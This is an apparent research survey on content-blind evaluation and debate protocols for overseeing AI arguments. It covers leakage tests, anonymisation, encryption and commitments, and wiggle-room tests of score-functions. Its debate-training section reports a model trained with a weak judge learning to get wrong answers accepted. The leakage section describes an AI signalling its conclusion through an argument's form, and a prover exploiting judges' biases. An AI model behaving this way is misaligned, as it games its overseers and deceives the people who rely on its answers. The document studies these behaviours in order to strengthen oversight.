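*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) simplifies the procedure. The prover divides a claim into subclaims and says which are true. Its opponent can win at once by showing that the argument is too fragile. Otherwise, the opponent picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities calculated from the argument's structure. The process repeats until a person judges the last subclaim. The opponent doesn't need to know which subclaims are false.

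If the argument has d levels, one run exposes a false claim with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that is 1 in 64, so 300 runs would expose it about 99% of the time. If each claim had 99 subclaims, checking every claim at the bottom level would take 970,299 judgements. The guarantee applies to each question separately, and honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does.

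Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it learns about human judgement only by asking people about individual claims. For the chain of 100 steps, a checker that is right 95% of the time has to ask about at least 90 of them. Stepwise evaluation can therefore save a lot of work on arguments with plenty of independent evidence, but almost none on a long chain.

### What happened when researchers trained the models

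In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) describe what they call the first attempt to train language models in prover-estimator debate. They used small Llama models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on questions about long reading passages. The training did not work. The smallest model's accuracy as an estimator stayed around 60%, and the prover's rewards stayed near or below zero. In a sample debate, the subclaims drifted from the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave a probability close to 50% every time.

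Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and how such models learn, and they deny that scale alone explains it. But their experiment can't separate these explanations, because their models were very small, their debates were shallow, and they ran the larger models only briefly. They do not regard the result as a refutation of the theory, and they did not test obfuscated arguments.

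Debate training has worked better when the judge sees everything. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Google DeepMind trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. When the judge saw only the solutions, the model learned to get wrong answers accepted, and its accuracy fell as its rewards rose. Adding a critic that attacked each solution largely prevented this. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. The researchers had to limit the critic to 150 words, because otherwise it won almost every debate by writing more.

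Elasky and colleagues also showed the judge the full problem and answer, but did not train the models. A critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairs of models. In one case, the judge had approved a faulty program after trying a few sample inputs. The critic supplied an impossible request that the program would accept, and the judge checked it and changed its verdict. In another pair, the critic correctly said that a program failed when the input was zero, but the judge approved the program, citing a nonexistent line of code that handled this case.

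If a critic reads the whole answer, a judge might be able to check such a point without seeing the rest. Neither team tested this.

| Method | What the judge sees | Is the main conclusion hidden? |
|---|---|---|
| Ought's claim trees | One step | Yes, except from judges of the top step |
| Prover-estimator debate as announced in 2025 | The current claim, its subclaims and the estimates in each round | No |
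| Prover-estimator debate in the full paper | The last subclaim | Yes, unless the subclaim reveals it |
| Li and colleagues' protocol | The last subclaim | Yes, but someone must confirm that the subclaims would settle the conclusion |
| Kenton and colleagues' training | The question, solution and critique | No |
| Elasky and colleagues' debates | The question, solution and arguments | No |

In prover-estimator debate, the estimator reads the whole argument and might be biased against its conclusion. Unlike a biased translator, it loses points when its probabilities are inconsistent or the person judging the last round disagrees. But that person can be biased too. One commenter on the 2025 announcement asked what would happen if people always found claims with a negative tone less probable. The prover writes the subclaims and chooses which one people judge, so it could exploit that habit even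 if the judges never learned what the debate was about. Irving agreed that systematic human errors are a serious problem, and said that protocols might be able to withstand some kinds.

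## Can the judge guess what has been hidden?

Hiding a conclusion does little good if the judge can work it out from what is left. Even a hunch about which side an argument takes could affect the rating. The working definition of leakage is how much better the best guesser does with the stripped argument T(x) than without it. Nobody appears to have measured this for arguments with hidden conclusions, but researchers have run similar tests on product reviews, scientific papers, online comments and company reports.

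### How to measure leakage

A basic test has four steps:

1. Collect arguments, record which side each one takes, and apply T to all of them.
2. Show a guesser some of the stripped arguments along with the answers, so that it can learn any patterns.
3. Have it guess the side of the remaining arguments.
4. Subtract the success rate of a guesser who sees nothing.

The result is a lower bound, because a better guesser might find clues that this one missed.

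Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models (or Humans) Disentangle Text?*, ran a test like this on 2,000 Amazon reviews. They told language models to rewrite each review so that nobody could tell whether it was positive or negative, while keeping everything else. Then they trained a simple program to guess the sentiment and the type of product from the rewritten text.

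| Version of the reviews | Sentiment guessed correctly | Product type guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.5% | 94.6% |
| GPT-4, told only to paraphrase | 89.9% | 95.1% |
| GPT-4, told to hide the sentiment (best method) | 75.7% | 94.5% |
| People, told to hide the sentiment (152 reviews) | 80.0% | 84.2% |

About half of the reviews were positive, so a blind guess would be right about half the time. Measured against that baseline, GPT-4's best rewriting reduced the leakage from 38 percentage points to 25. People were no better at rewriting, although their figure has a margin of error of about 15 points. The program could sometimes still detect the sentiment in GPT-4's rewrites when human readers struggled to, so having a person check the stripped text is a poor test of leakage.

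The program learned from the rewritten reviews. If it had been trained on the originals, it would have looked for words like "terrible", which GPT-4 had removed, and could have missed whatever replaced them. *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (2026) describes a quicker test, which gives a language model the same guessing instructions for the original and the anonymised text and compares the results. This test needs no training, but it may miss patterns that the rewriting introduces.

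### Clues in the bus-line argument

Replacing the content of the bus-line argument with letters removes any mention of buses, but leaves "12%", "the year after" and a before-and-after comparison. Someone with the town's traffic reports could search for a count that fell 12% in a year. An LLM judge might have read those reports during training.

The before-and-after comparison is a clue even when the number is hidden. Suppose a collection contains 50 arguments that a policy had an effect and 50 that a policy had none. If 40 of the first group compare before and after, and only 10 of the second group do, a guesser who doesn't know what the policies are can use this clue alone and be right 80% of the time. Chance would give 50%, so the leakage is 30 points.

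Replacing "12%" with "some amount" would defeat the search, but then the judge could not ask whether 12% is a large change. An AI could also deliberately signal its conclusion through the form of its argument, such as the order of the premises. The usual remedy is to rewrite every argument in one standard form.

The average leakage doesn't show how evenly the clues are spread. If a blind guess is right half the time, a leakage of 5 points could mean that every argument gives a slight hint, or that one in ten reveals its side completely and the rest reveal nothing.

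### How often referees identify authors

Double-blind review hides authors' names from referees, but referees can try to guess them. *Effectiveness of Anonymization in Double-Blind Review* (Le Goues, Brun and colleagues, 2017) reports such guesses from three conferences on software engineering and programming languages. Referees used the review form to say whether they thought they knew an author's identity and, if so, to name their guess.

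| | ASE 2016 | OOPSLA 2016 | PLDI 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of reviews | 1,029 | 636 | 1,154 |
| Reviews that named an author correctly | 9.8% | 25.6% | 19.1% |
| Share correct among reviews with a guess | 72.1% | 85.3% | 74.1% |
| Papers with at least one correct guess | 24.6% | 50.0% | 44.1% |

Le Goues and colleagues consider this anonymisation imperfect but fairly effective, since most reviews contained no correct guess. But referees with only a vague suspicion may have left the question blank, so the table probably understates what they could have guessed. Some papers were also much easier to identify than others. At PLDI, 13% of the papers accounted for 40% of the guesses.

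The most common clue at ASE was the paper's topic, which referees mentioned 75 times, compared with 31 times for obvious references to the authors' earlier work, data or code. Authors can remove such references, but referees couldn't review a paper in the usual way without knowing its topic.

PLDI accepted 22.3% of the papers whose authors someone had identified, 25.0% of those for which every guess was wrong, and only 6.8% of those that nobody had tried to guess. The high rate for wrong guesses is some evidence against favouritism towards the identified authors. Le Goues and colleagues suggest that referees may have associated good work with well-known researchers, in which case the quality of the paper prompted the guess.

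Referees can also look a paper up. Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022) surveyed referees anonymously at two double-blind computer science conferences. At ICML 2021, 36% of 753 respondents said they had deliberately searched online for a paper they were reviewing, as did 42% of 97 respondents at EC 2021. Only 16% of ICML's referees responded, and those who had broken the blinding may have been less willing to answer, so the true shares may be higher. More than a third of the submissions to each conference were online before the review ended. Leakage therefore depends on what the judge can look up as well as on what T removes. An LLM judge with web access could run the same kind of search.

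### Guessing from a shortlist

Language models can narrow down a paper's authors from very little text. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, Gloire and Mitra (2026) gave models the title and abstract of a paper published after the models were trained, along with five possible authors. Qwen2.5-72B, an older open model, ranked the true author first 42% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. Twenty graduate researchers did so 11% of the time, which is worse than chance, so they are a poor baseline for judging the model.

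The model's success depended heavily on who the other four candidates were. For each paper, the researchers made a shortlist of the names the model rated most likely, adding names until its total confidence in them reached 50%. The last column below is calculated from the average length of these shortlists.

| Source of the other candidates | Average length of shortlist | Shortlists with the true author | Expected from random shortlists of that length |
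|---|---|---|---|
| Random authors from unrelated fields | 1.82 names | 84.1% | 36% |
| Experts found through Semantic Scholar | 1.95 names | 61.6% | 39% |
| Experts found through OpenAlex | 2.78 names | 51.5% | 56% |

OpenAlex, a database of research papers, supplied the candidates whose work was most similar to the true author's. With those candidates, the model's shortlists were no better than random. A leakage test should therefore offer the guesser the alternatives that matter to the judge. Telling an argument about buses from one about vaccines is much easier than telling whether an argument says that a bus line cut traffic or that it didn't.

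### What language models infer from anonymised text

Removing the words that state a fact often leaves other words that imply it. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone complaining online about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn". GPT-4 inferred that the writer lived in Melbourne, where hook turns are common.

Staab and colleagues collected comments from 520 Reddit users and recorded what a careful reader could work out about them, such as their age, location and income. GPT-4 got 85.5% of these facts right. The researchers then ran the comments through a commercial anonymiser, which removed the names, places, dates and numbers it detected. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86% to about 55%.

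The anonymiser worked best on facts that people could easily spot. GPT-4's accuracy on these fell from 85.0% to 43.9%, while on moderately hard facts, which took more reasoning, it fell only from 77.9% to 64.2%. An argument's conclusion is probably more like the harder facts, because a reader can often work it out from the premises.

An anonymiser can do better if it can use a guesser's inferences. *Large Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (2024) describes a method in which one language model tries to infer personal facts from a text, and the anonymiser rewrites the text to remove the clues. After several rounds, the text was more private and more useful than the output of conventional tools.

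Guessers have also improved. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) describes a system that matches accounts belonging to the same person. A language model picks out identifying details, searches for similar accounts and compares the best candidates. At best, the system found 68% of the true matches, and 90% of the matches it proposed were correct. The best method without a language model found almost none at that precision. Text that was effectively anonymous a few years ago may no longer be. Rewriting, unlike encryption, offers no guarantee against a better guesser, so overseers would have to repeat any leakage test as models improve.

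### Entity neutering in finance

Researchers in finance have a practical reason to hide what a text is about. To test whether a language model can predict a company's future from its reports, they often use old reports, but the model may have learned in training what happened next. They call this look-ahead bias. In 2025, Engelberg and colleagues proposed a remedy they call entity neutering:

1. A language model replaces names, dates and other identifying details with placeholders.
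2. Another language model tries to name the company and the date.
3. If it succeeds, the first model paraphrases the text, and the guesser tries again.
4. If the guesser still succeeds, the process starts again with stricter instructions.

Engelberg and colleagues removed identifying details from more than 500,000 financial news articles. Language models then identified the company no more often than chance. For articles whose company the models could not identify, the sentiment measured from the original and edited versions matched more than 90% of the time.

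In *Anonymization and Information Loss*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied the method, with at most three rounds, to transcripts of earnings calls, in which executives discuss a company's results. They compared it with a program that only substitutes placeholders. GPT-4o-mini read each version and estimated the risk that the rating agency S&P would downgrade the company's credit within a year. The last column shows how much the actual chance of a downgrade rose when this estimate rose by one standard deviation, so a larger number means a more informative estimate.

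| Version of the transcript | Company guessed | Date guessed | Rise in chance of a downgrade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Not tested | Not tested | 6.1 points |
| Placeholders only | 66.88% | 6.03% | 4.7 points |
| Entity neutering | 9.04% | 2.81% | 4.9 points |

The company's name could be guessed far less often from neutered transcripts than from those with placeholders, yet neutering preserved about as much useful information. Hiding more therefore does not always reduce accuracy further. But GPT-4o-mini both rewrote the transcripts and made the final guesses, so a stronger model might recognise more of the companies.

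Both methods made the estimates less informative. Memory is unlikely to explain the original text's advantage, because the calls took place after the model's training data ended. Much of the useful information was in the numbers and the names of companies and people. In an example from Wu and colleagues, laying off 10,000 workers may be a sign of deeper trouble at a failing retailer but of good discipline at a profitable technology company, and a model given only "FIRM_1" can't distinguish the two. They attribute about 59% of the loss to the model interpreting the same passage differently, and the rest to it losing a reason or relying on another passage.

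Hiding names can also help. Glasserman and Lin found that a model's readings of news headlines from the period its training covered predicted stock returns better without company names. General knowledge about the companies had apparently interfered with its reading of the headlines.

Engelberg and colleagues treat the difference between the original and neutered results as an upper limit on look-ahead bias. Wu and colleagues reply that the difference also includes the effect of lost information, since they found a difference even where memory could hardly have helped. Similarly, when a judge of arguments changes its rating after seeing the conclusion, the change may reflect bias, the information that blinding had removed, or both. A researcher could estimate the effect of lost information separately by testing the judge on questions about which it has no opinion.

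A judge may also rely on the hidden fact more than on the text. *Do Earnings Calls Help Predict Financial Restatements?* (2026) reports that a model could still recognise companies in masked transcripts. Given only a company's name, the model predicted later corrections to the accounts almost as well as from the full transcript. A second test for content-blind evaluation could be to have the judge rate the conclusion alone, then the whole argument, and compare the two ratings. A close match would suggest that leakage could greatly distort its blind ratings.

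Hiding has worked better when the hidden information is a label rather than part of the text's meaning. *From Knowing to Doing* (2026) describes a test of AI stock traders that replaced company symbols and dates with aliases and changed the aliases between runs. Ten attackers tried to reverse the aliases and recovered both the company and the date at most 1.5% of the time. That figure doesn't count cases where an attacker recovered only one.

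### Why some leakage is unavoidable

Even a judge who responds only to quality may reveal which side an argument takes. Suppose half of the arguments about the bus line say that it cut traffic and half say that it didn't, and that 70% of the first half and 40% of the second are sound. A perfect judge accepts only the sound arguments and rejects the rest. Someone who saw only the verdicts could guess that every accepted argument says "cut" and every rejected one says "didn't", and would be right 65% of the time, 15 points better than chance.

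If T leaks nothing, no judge can reach these verdicts, because a perfectly blind judge accepts the same share of each side's arguments. If that share is 55%, the judge wrongly rejects at least 15% of the arguments on the better side and wrongly accepts at least 15% of the arguments on the other side. Changing the share would move errors from one side to the other, but the two error rates would still add up to at least 30%.

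Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved this for programs that make decisions about people without using their sex or race. If a program accepts two groups at the same rate, its error rates for the two groups add up to at least the difference between the shares that deserve acceptance. They also proved a version for partial hiding, which can be restated in terms of leakage. If the two sides are equally common, D is the difference between their shares of sound arguments and L is the leakage, then

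average error rate ≥ D/2 − L.

In the bus-line example, D is 30 points. The judge is wrong at least 15% of the time with no leakage and at least 10% of the time with 5 points of leakage. The formula allows a perfect judge only if leakage is 15 points or more.

The formula gives the minimum loss of accuracy, and the actual loss depends on the method and the data. Zhao and Gordon trained a program to predict from US census records whether people earned at least $50,000 a year, as 31.0% of the men and 11.3% of the women did. Without any hiding, the program was wrong 15.7% of the time, and the share of people it predicted to be high earners differed by 18.9 percentage points between the sexes. Training it to hide people's sex reduced this difference to 3.2 points and raised the error rate only to 16.6%. Stronger hiding reduced the difference only to 2.8 points but raised the error rate to 20.1%.

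A less demanding aim is to hide the side only among arguments of equal quality. Sound arguments would then look the same whichever side they supported, and so would unsound ones. According to *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026), if the groups differ in quality, this still leaks some information about the side overall, unless the judge loses all information about quality. In the bus-line example, 70% of one side's arguments would look sound, compared with 40% of the other's, and the two collections could look the same only if sound arguments looked just like unsound ones.

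Hiding which side an argument supports, among equally good arguments, seems the better aim for content-blind evaluation. Any remaining leakage would come from differences in quality, which the judge is supposed to notice. Rewarding abstraction functions for the lowest possible leakage, as Barstad's scoring might, could also reward them for hiding quality. To check whether T hides the side among equally good arguments, researchers would need arguments that people have already sorted into sound and unsound. These are easiest to find on settled questions, where a blind judge is least needed.

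## Can cryptography let a judge check what it cannot read?

Rewriting an argument can leave clues to its content that a better guesser will find. Cryptography can give firmer guarantees, but its methods hide different things, and some don't hide what a content-blind judge must not see.

| Method | What the judge receives | What stays hidden from the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof | A statement and evidence that it is true | Why it is true |
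| Instance hiding | A disguised question | The real question and its answer |
| Secure multi-party computation | One share of the data, and sometimes the result | The rest of the data |
| Homomorphic encryption | Encrypted text | The text and the score |
| Functional encryption | Encrypted text and the score | Whatever the score does not reveal |
| Commitment | A sealed conclusion | The conclusion, until someone opens it |

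### Proving a statement without showing why it is true

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing why it is true. *Trust, but verify* (2025) credits the idea to a 1985 paper by Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff.

A small example uses arithmetic modulo 23, which keeps only the remainder after division by 23, so 5² = 25 becomes 2. The powers from 5⁰ to 5²¹ give every number from 1 to 22 exactly once, in a scrambled order, and then the sequence repeats. Computing a power is easy, but working back from the result to the exponent is very hard when the numbers are hundreds of digits long.

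Suppose a prover knows that 5⁶ gives 8 and wants to show a verifier that they know the exponent, without revealing it.

1. The prover picks a random number k from 0 to 21, say 3, and sends 5³, which is 10.
2. The verifier tosses a coin and asks either for k or for k plus the secret exponent.
3. If the answer is 3, the verifier checks that 5³ gives 10. If the answer is 9, the verifier checks that 5⁹ gives the same result as 10 × 8. Both give 11.

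Subtracting one answer from the other would reveal the exponent, but the verifier gets only one of them, and each answer alone is a random number. A prover who does not know the exponent can prepare for only one of the two questions, so they pass each round half the time. Their chance of passing 20 rounds is about one in a million.

The verifier knows from the start what the prover claims. If a proof like this were applied directly to the bus-line argument, the judge would learn that the bus line cut car traffic but would not see the premises, which is nearly the reverse of what a content-blind judge needs.

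The judge could stay blind if the statement were about the score instead, such as "this sealed file contains an argument that the published program scores at 61%". *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a similar system that lets an auditor check a developer's claim about the result of training a language model without seeing the model's weights (its internal numbers) or its training data. The developer has to commit to the model before learning the test data, so that it can't tailor the model to the test. An AI should likewise have to commit to its argument before it learns which steps reviewers will spot-check.

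Such proofs require a lot of computation for large programs. *Trust, but verify* rejects the idea of using 100 times as much computing power just to verify a language model's output.

### Getting an answer without revealing the question

Instance hiding is closer to content-blind evaluation. *On Hiding Information from an Oracle* (Abadi, Feigenbaum and Kilian, 1989) considers someone who needs an answer that only a more powerful helper can compute, but does not want the helper to learn the question. The asker sends a disguised question and works out the real answer from the reply.

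Suppose the asker wants to know which power of 5 gives 8 modulo 23.

1. The asker picks a random exponent from 0 to 21, say 9, and computes 5⁹, which is 11.
2. The asker multiplies 8 by 11 to get 88, which leaves 19, and sends 19 to the helper.
3. The helper answers that 5¹⁵ gives 19.
4. The asker subtracts 9 from 15 and gets 6.

If the subtraction gives a negative number, the asker adds 22, because the powers repeat after 22 steps.

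The helper learns nothing about the 8, however good it is at guessing. The 19 could have come from 8 × 5⁹, 2 × 5¹³ or 1 × 5¹⁵. For every possible original number, exactly one of the 22 multipliers produces 19, and the asker was equally likely to pick any of them. This holds only if the asker picks a new exponent for each question. If two questions shared an exponent, the difference between the helper's answers would equal the difference between the true answers.

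In this example, the asker can confirm the answer by computing 5⁶, but many other problems have no such check, so the asker has to trust the helper.

The trick depends on algebra, because multiplying by 5⁹ adds 9 to the exponent and leaves a question as meaningful as the original. Disguising the bus-line argument the same way would require an operation that turns it into a random argument about something else, whose quality differs from the original's by a known amount. Nobody knows of such an operation for ordinary arguments. The nearest equivalent is renaming the terms of a syllogism, which hides the terms and preserves whether the argument is valid, but leaves its form visible.

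A perfect disguise seems impossible even for arguments in formal logic. *Encrypted Queries to Multiple Oracles* (1990) describes the main result of Abadi and colleagues' paper as negative. If a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is true, nobody with ordinary computing power can get the answer to an NP-hard problem from a single helper while revealing only the question's length. NP-hard problems are at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check, and they include deciding whether an argument built from "and", "or" and "not" is valid.

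The 1990 paper gets better results with several helpers who can't communicate during the procedure. Another way around the limit is to give up perfect secrecy and rely, as most encryption does, on the helper being unable to solve certain mathematical problems in a realistic amount of time.

### Revealing only the score

Secure multi-party computation lets several computers calculate a result from data that none of them can read. Suppose two servers have to add the ratings of P1 and P2 in the bus-line argument, 98 and 70. The owner of the ratings splits each one into two random-looking shares whose sum matches the rating in its last three digits.

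| | Server A | Server B | Sum, last three digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of P1 | 412 | 686 | 98 |
| Rating of P2 | 905 | 165 | 70 |
| Total | 317 | 851 | 168 |

Each server adds its own column, and the two totals together give 168. A single share could belong to any rating, so neither server learns anything unless they combine their data. Multiplication is harder because the servers have to exchange messages. *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) notes that running a language model this way requires many rounds of communication and assumes that the servers do not collude.

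Homomorphic encryption needs only one server. The owner of an argument encrypts it, and the server uses the encrypted text to calculate an encrypted score that only the owner can read.

Functional encryption comes closest to what a content-blind judge needs. The owner issues a key for one chosen function, and anyone with this key and the encrypted argument can learn the function's value but nothing else about the argument. If the function computes a score, the judge learns only the score. The practical schemes handle simple functions such as weighted sums, which are far simpler than a language model. A poorly chosen function can also leak content. For example, one that returned 1 whenever the conclusion contained "cut" would reveal which side the argument takes.

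All three methods can guarantee who sees what, but none of them provides a function that measures an argument's quality. They also do not make an existing judge less biased. Encryption hides the text from the people who run the server, but a language model running under encryption performs the same calculations as it would on unencrypted text, apart from small errors, so its scores still depend on the content. If it gives a low score to every argument for drinking bleach, it will still do so when the text is encrypted.

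Encryption could enforce the restriction in Barstad's proposal that one part of the program receives only node scores and links. But an overseer who controls the computers can do this more easily by not passing the text to that part. Encryption is more useful when the parties distrust each other, for example if the bus company and its opponents both want a score from a server that neither controls.

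### What it costs to run a language model under encryption

Homomorphic encryption is slow partly because common schemes allow only addition and multiplication on encrypted numbers, so engineers have to approximate a language model's other operations using these two.

Park and colleagues ran Llama-2-7B on eight graphics processors. The model took 85 seconds to process an input of 4,096 tokens (words or parts of words), only the last 128 of them encrypted, and then 33 seconds to produce each output token. *Cachemir* (2026) reports 1.61 minutes per output token for Llama-3-8B. A judge that explained its verdict in 200 tokens would need almost two hours at the first speed and more than five at the second. A judge that returned only a score would need one or two tokens.

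In *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the same model on 128 encrypted tokens in 366 seconds on a single H100 processor. An earlier method took 1,652 seconds on the same hardware. The bus-line argument is about 45 words long, so it would fit within 128 tokens.

Their approximations barely affected how well the unencrypted model predicted text. For the encrypted model, their only evidence is that it predicted the expected next token in all three runs on one input. They also assume the server follows the procedure honestly, because encryption alone would not expose a server that returned a false score. The server can also see how long the text is, which is a clue if arguments for one side tend to be longer. Padding every argument to the same length would remove that clue.

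Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues (2026) survey such systems in *SoK* and estimate that encrypted language models run about 10,000 times slower than unencrypted ones. Only a fifth of the systems both encrypt the whole prompt and run a standard model without retraining or redesign. The largest models had 8 billion parameters, so an encrypted judge would have to be small for now. Many of the models that showed strong bias in Zahraei and colleagues' tests were about this size.

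### Sealing the conclusion until the judge has decided

Commitments take much less computation. A commitment lets an author fix a conclusion in advance while keeping it hidden. The author puts the conclusion through a hash function, which turns any text into a short code. In practice, nobody can find a second text with the same code. The author publishes the code before the judge scores the argument and reveals the conclusion afterwards. Anyone can then check that the conclusion matches the code.

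The author also has to add a long random number, called a salt, before computing the code. Without the salt, a judge who knew that the conclusion was either "cut" or "didn't cut" could compute the code for each and see which one matched.

The bus-line argument and its mirror image look identical once an abstraction function has removed the direction of the change. If "E changed M" received a high score, the author could afterwards claim it for either side. A commitment would prevent this by sealing the original text and the meanings of the letters in advance.

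Judges can make commitments too. *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026) proposes that a language-model judge publish a sealed score and later reveal the score and the salt. A blockchain, a shared public record that is hard to alter, keeps track of the order of events. The proposal responds to the problem that outsiders cannot check an organiser's claim that a test was blind. But a sealed score shows only that the judge did not change it later, and the judge might still have learned the hidden information before scoring.

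### Testing a judge without an answer key

*Algorithmically Establishing Trust in Evaluators* (de Wynter, 2025) also uses the question-and-answer format of zero-knowledge proofs to test judges. It proposes the No-Data Algorithm, which is meant to show whether an evaluator can be trusted to label items correctly when the verifier has no correct labels. The algorithm omits the secrecy of zero-knowledge proofs, so the verifier sees everything it needs to check.

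The algorithm assumes that each label follows from a rubric (a list of yes-or-no criteria) and a rule for combining the answers, such as a majority vote. Both sides have the rubric, but the verifier does not know the rule. For each item x, the procedure is as follows.

1. The evaluator produces a second item, x′, that it says should get the same label, and can't change it afterwards.
2. The verifier picks one of two challenges at random. One checks whether x and x′ get the same answers on the rubric. The other checks whether their parts match on every criterion, including the separate clauses of compound criteria.
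3. If the evaluator fails, it fails on that item. If it passes, the process repeats with a new x′, for up to r rounds.

The second challenge exists because two items can meet a compound criterion for different reasons. For example, some strings meet the criterion "starts with a zero or contains 10101, but not both" because of how they start, and others because of what they contain. The algorithm can also flip the label of a failed item, but the main result is the share of items on which the evaluator passes every round.

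According to de Wynter, an evaluator that doesn't know the correct label passes r rounds with probability (1/4)ʳ, or 1.6% for three rounds. This appears too optimistic, because de Wynter accepts that a cheat can prepare an x′ that passes one challenge but not the other. Each challenge comes up half the time, so such a cheat has a 1/2 chance of passing each round, like the cheat in the zero-knowledge example, and a 12.5% chance of passing three.

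More seriously, neither challenge tests the label. Both check only how x and x′ do on the rubric, so an evaluator that applies every criterion correctly but combines the answers using the wrong rule could pass every time.

The experiments tested evaluators both when they knew the rubric and when they only claimed to know it. The first experiment used strings of zeros and ones, with criteria such as having an even number of ones. The evaluators were the language model o3-mini and a decision tree, a simple program that learns a series of yes-or-no questions. In the second experiment, GPT-4.1 judged whether chatbot answers in West Frisian, a language with few labelled texts, met six criteria such as correct grammar. Four native speakers had labelled the answers, so de Wynter could measure the evaluator's accuracy.

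| Evaluator | Known rubric: items passed | Known rubric: labels correct | Unknown rubric: items passed | Unknown rubric: labels correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, strings | 100% | 62.2% | 4.8% | 54.2% |
| o3-mini, strings | 81.3% | 99.8% | 28.0% | 60.6% |
| GPT-4.1, West Frisian | 86.2% | 76.3% | 1.2% | 51.5% |

The algorithm clearly detected evaluators that were using the wrong rubric, but it was much worse at showing whose labels were right. The decision tree passed the algorithm's check on every item although more than a third of its labels were wrong, while o3-mini passed less often with almost perfect labels.

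In the West Frisian test, GPT-4.1 was also the verifier, with different prompts. De Wynter chose those prompts using labelled examples, so the test was not entirely free of labels. Qwen 2.5, a weaker evaluator, passed for only about 35% of items with the correct rubric, which suggests the method can also detect a lack of skill.

When the prover and verifier are both language models, they can share mistakes that no protocol rules out. *Trust but Verify* (2026), which has one language model defend its answers to another, says the classical guarantees do not carry over to such models. The prover may argue persuasively for a wrong answer, and the verifier may miss a valid objection.

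For arguments, the rubric might cover whether each premise has support and whether the conclusion follows. If the evaluator and the verifier both underrate arguments for bus lines on these criteria, they will agree and the evaluator will pass. The verifier would also have to read both arguments to apply such a rubric, so it would not be content-blind. A rubric about form alone would let the verifier work with letters in place of the arguments' terms, but for simple arguments like syllogisms, a program could then compute the verdict without an evaluator.

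## How could one tell that high scores go to true conclusions?

Blinding can keep a judge from favouring a conclusion, but an impartial judge can still be wrong. A program that scored arguments by counting commas would treat both sides of the bus-line dispute alike, but its scores wouldn't depend on which side was right. When people know the right answer to a question, they can check whether arguments for it score higher. Barstad proposed a test for questions whose answers nobody knows.

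### Arguing for a claim and its negation

In Barstad's test, AIs write the highest-scoring arguments they can for a claim and for its negation. If both score high, the score-function has what he calls wiggle room. The two conclusions can't both be true, so at least one high score went to a false conclusion, and people can see this without knowing which conclusion is false.

A score-function has wiggle room on a claim if at least one argument for the claim and at least one argument for its negation meet the cut-off for a high score. Barstad also wants score-functions to have reach, which is the range of questions on which at least one answer has a high-scoring argument. A function that rejects every argument has no wiggle room, but it has no reach either.

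The scores below are invented.

| Claim | Best argument for | Best argument against |
|---|---|---|
| There is no largest prime number | 99 | 12 |
| This program never divides by zero | 95 | 30 |
| The bus line cut car traffic | 82 | 78 |
| The bus line was worth its cost | 71 | 74 |

With a cut-off of 70, all four questions have high-scoring arguments, but both bus-line questions have them on each side. A cut-off of 80 removes the contradictions but leaves the question about cost with no high-scoring arguments. The function passes the test at this cut-off, although its answer about car traffic depends on a lead of four points. With a cut-off of 90, only the questions about primes and the program still have high-scoring arguments.

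Strict rules about wording also limit which conclusions an AI can argue for. Barstad gives the example of a rule that allows only terms with little ambiguity. Under such a rule, an AI might be unable to argue that the bus line was "worth its cost", because that depends on how people value clean air and shorter journeys. It could still argue that fares covered the running costs in the first year, but that wouldn't settle whether the line was worth its cost.

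### Contradictions between score-functions

A score-function that never gives high scores to one side of a dispute also passes this test. To catch such functions, Barstad repeats the search one level up. People first write rules for the score-functions they would permit. AIs then look for two permitted functions, each with little wiggle room, that give high scores to arguments for opposite conclusions.

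For example, the rules might permit one scoring function that deducts points for surveys and another that deducts points for traffic counters. Each could be consistent by itself, but one would support the bus line's opponents and the other its defenders. This contradiction would show that the rules are too loose.

| What people hold fixed | What the AIs look for |
|---|---|
| One score-function | High-scoring arguments for a claim and its negation |
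| One set of rules for score-functions | Two permitted functions that support opposite conclusions |
| Several sets of rules, each strict in a different way | Opposite conclusions supported by functions from any of the sets |

If rules that are strict in different ways all lead to the same conclusions, more than one safeguard may be working. But the search can expose a biased function only if the rules also allow another function that disagrees with it.

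### From few contradictions to good judgement

Barstad's argument for trusting a score-function that survives these searches runs roughly as follows:

1. A score-function that reliably picks out good human judgement has low wiggle room.
2. A score-function with low wiggle room either picks out good human judgement, is intelligent enough to work out which conclusions to favour, or has favoured conclusions built in.
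3. Limits on the function's code and information can rule out intelligence and built-in favourites.
4. Sufficiently well-trained AIs can establish whether wiggle room is low.
5. Therefore, a function that obeys the limits and survives the search picks out good human judgement.

Wiggle room can be high even when reviewers have good judgement, if they see one argument at a time. Someone who has read two arguments for contradictory conclusions can't reasonably think that their chances of being sound add up to more than 100%. But if one reviewer reads only the bus-line argument and another reads only the argument that drivers switched bridges, each might reasonably be 80% confident in the argument they read. Barstad avoids this problem by counting only correct evaluations as good, but a function that accepted only correct evaluations might have very little reach.

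The list of possible sources of low wiggle room is also incomplete. If most reviewers make the same mistake, a simple and unbiased function can turn their answers into consistent but wrong scores. So can a function that relies on a biased prediction program.

Limits on code are meant to keep out rules that favour one conclusion, but they do not cover the prediction programs. Blinding can also fail, because a clue that today's guessers miss may still affect the score.

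An AI that claims low wiggle room would lose points if another AI found a contradiction, and it would lose more the more confident it had been. This penalty encourages AIs to search for contradictions, but it does not show that any of them has searched well enough.

### How easily a search can miss contradictions

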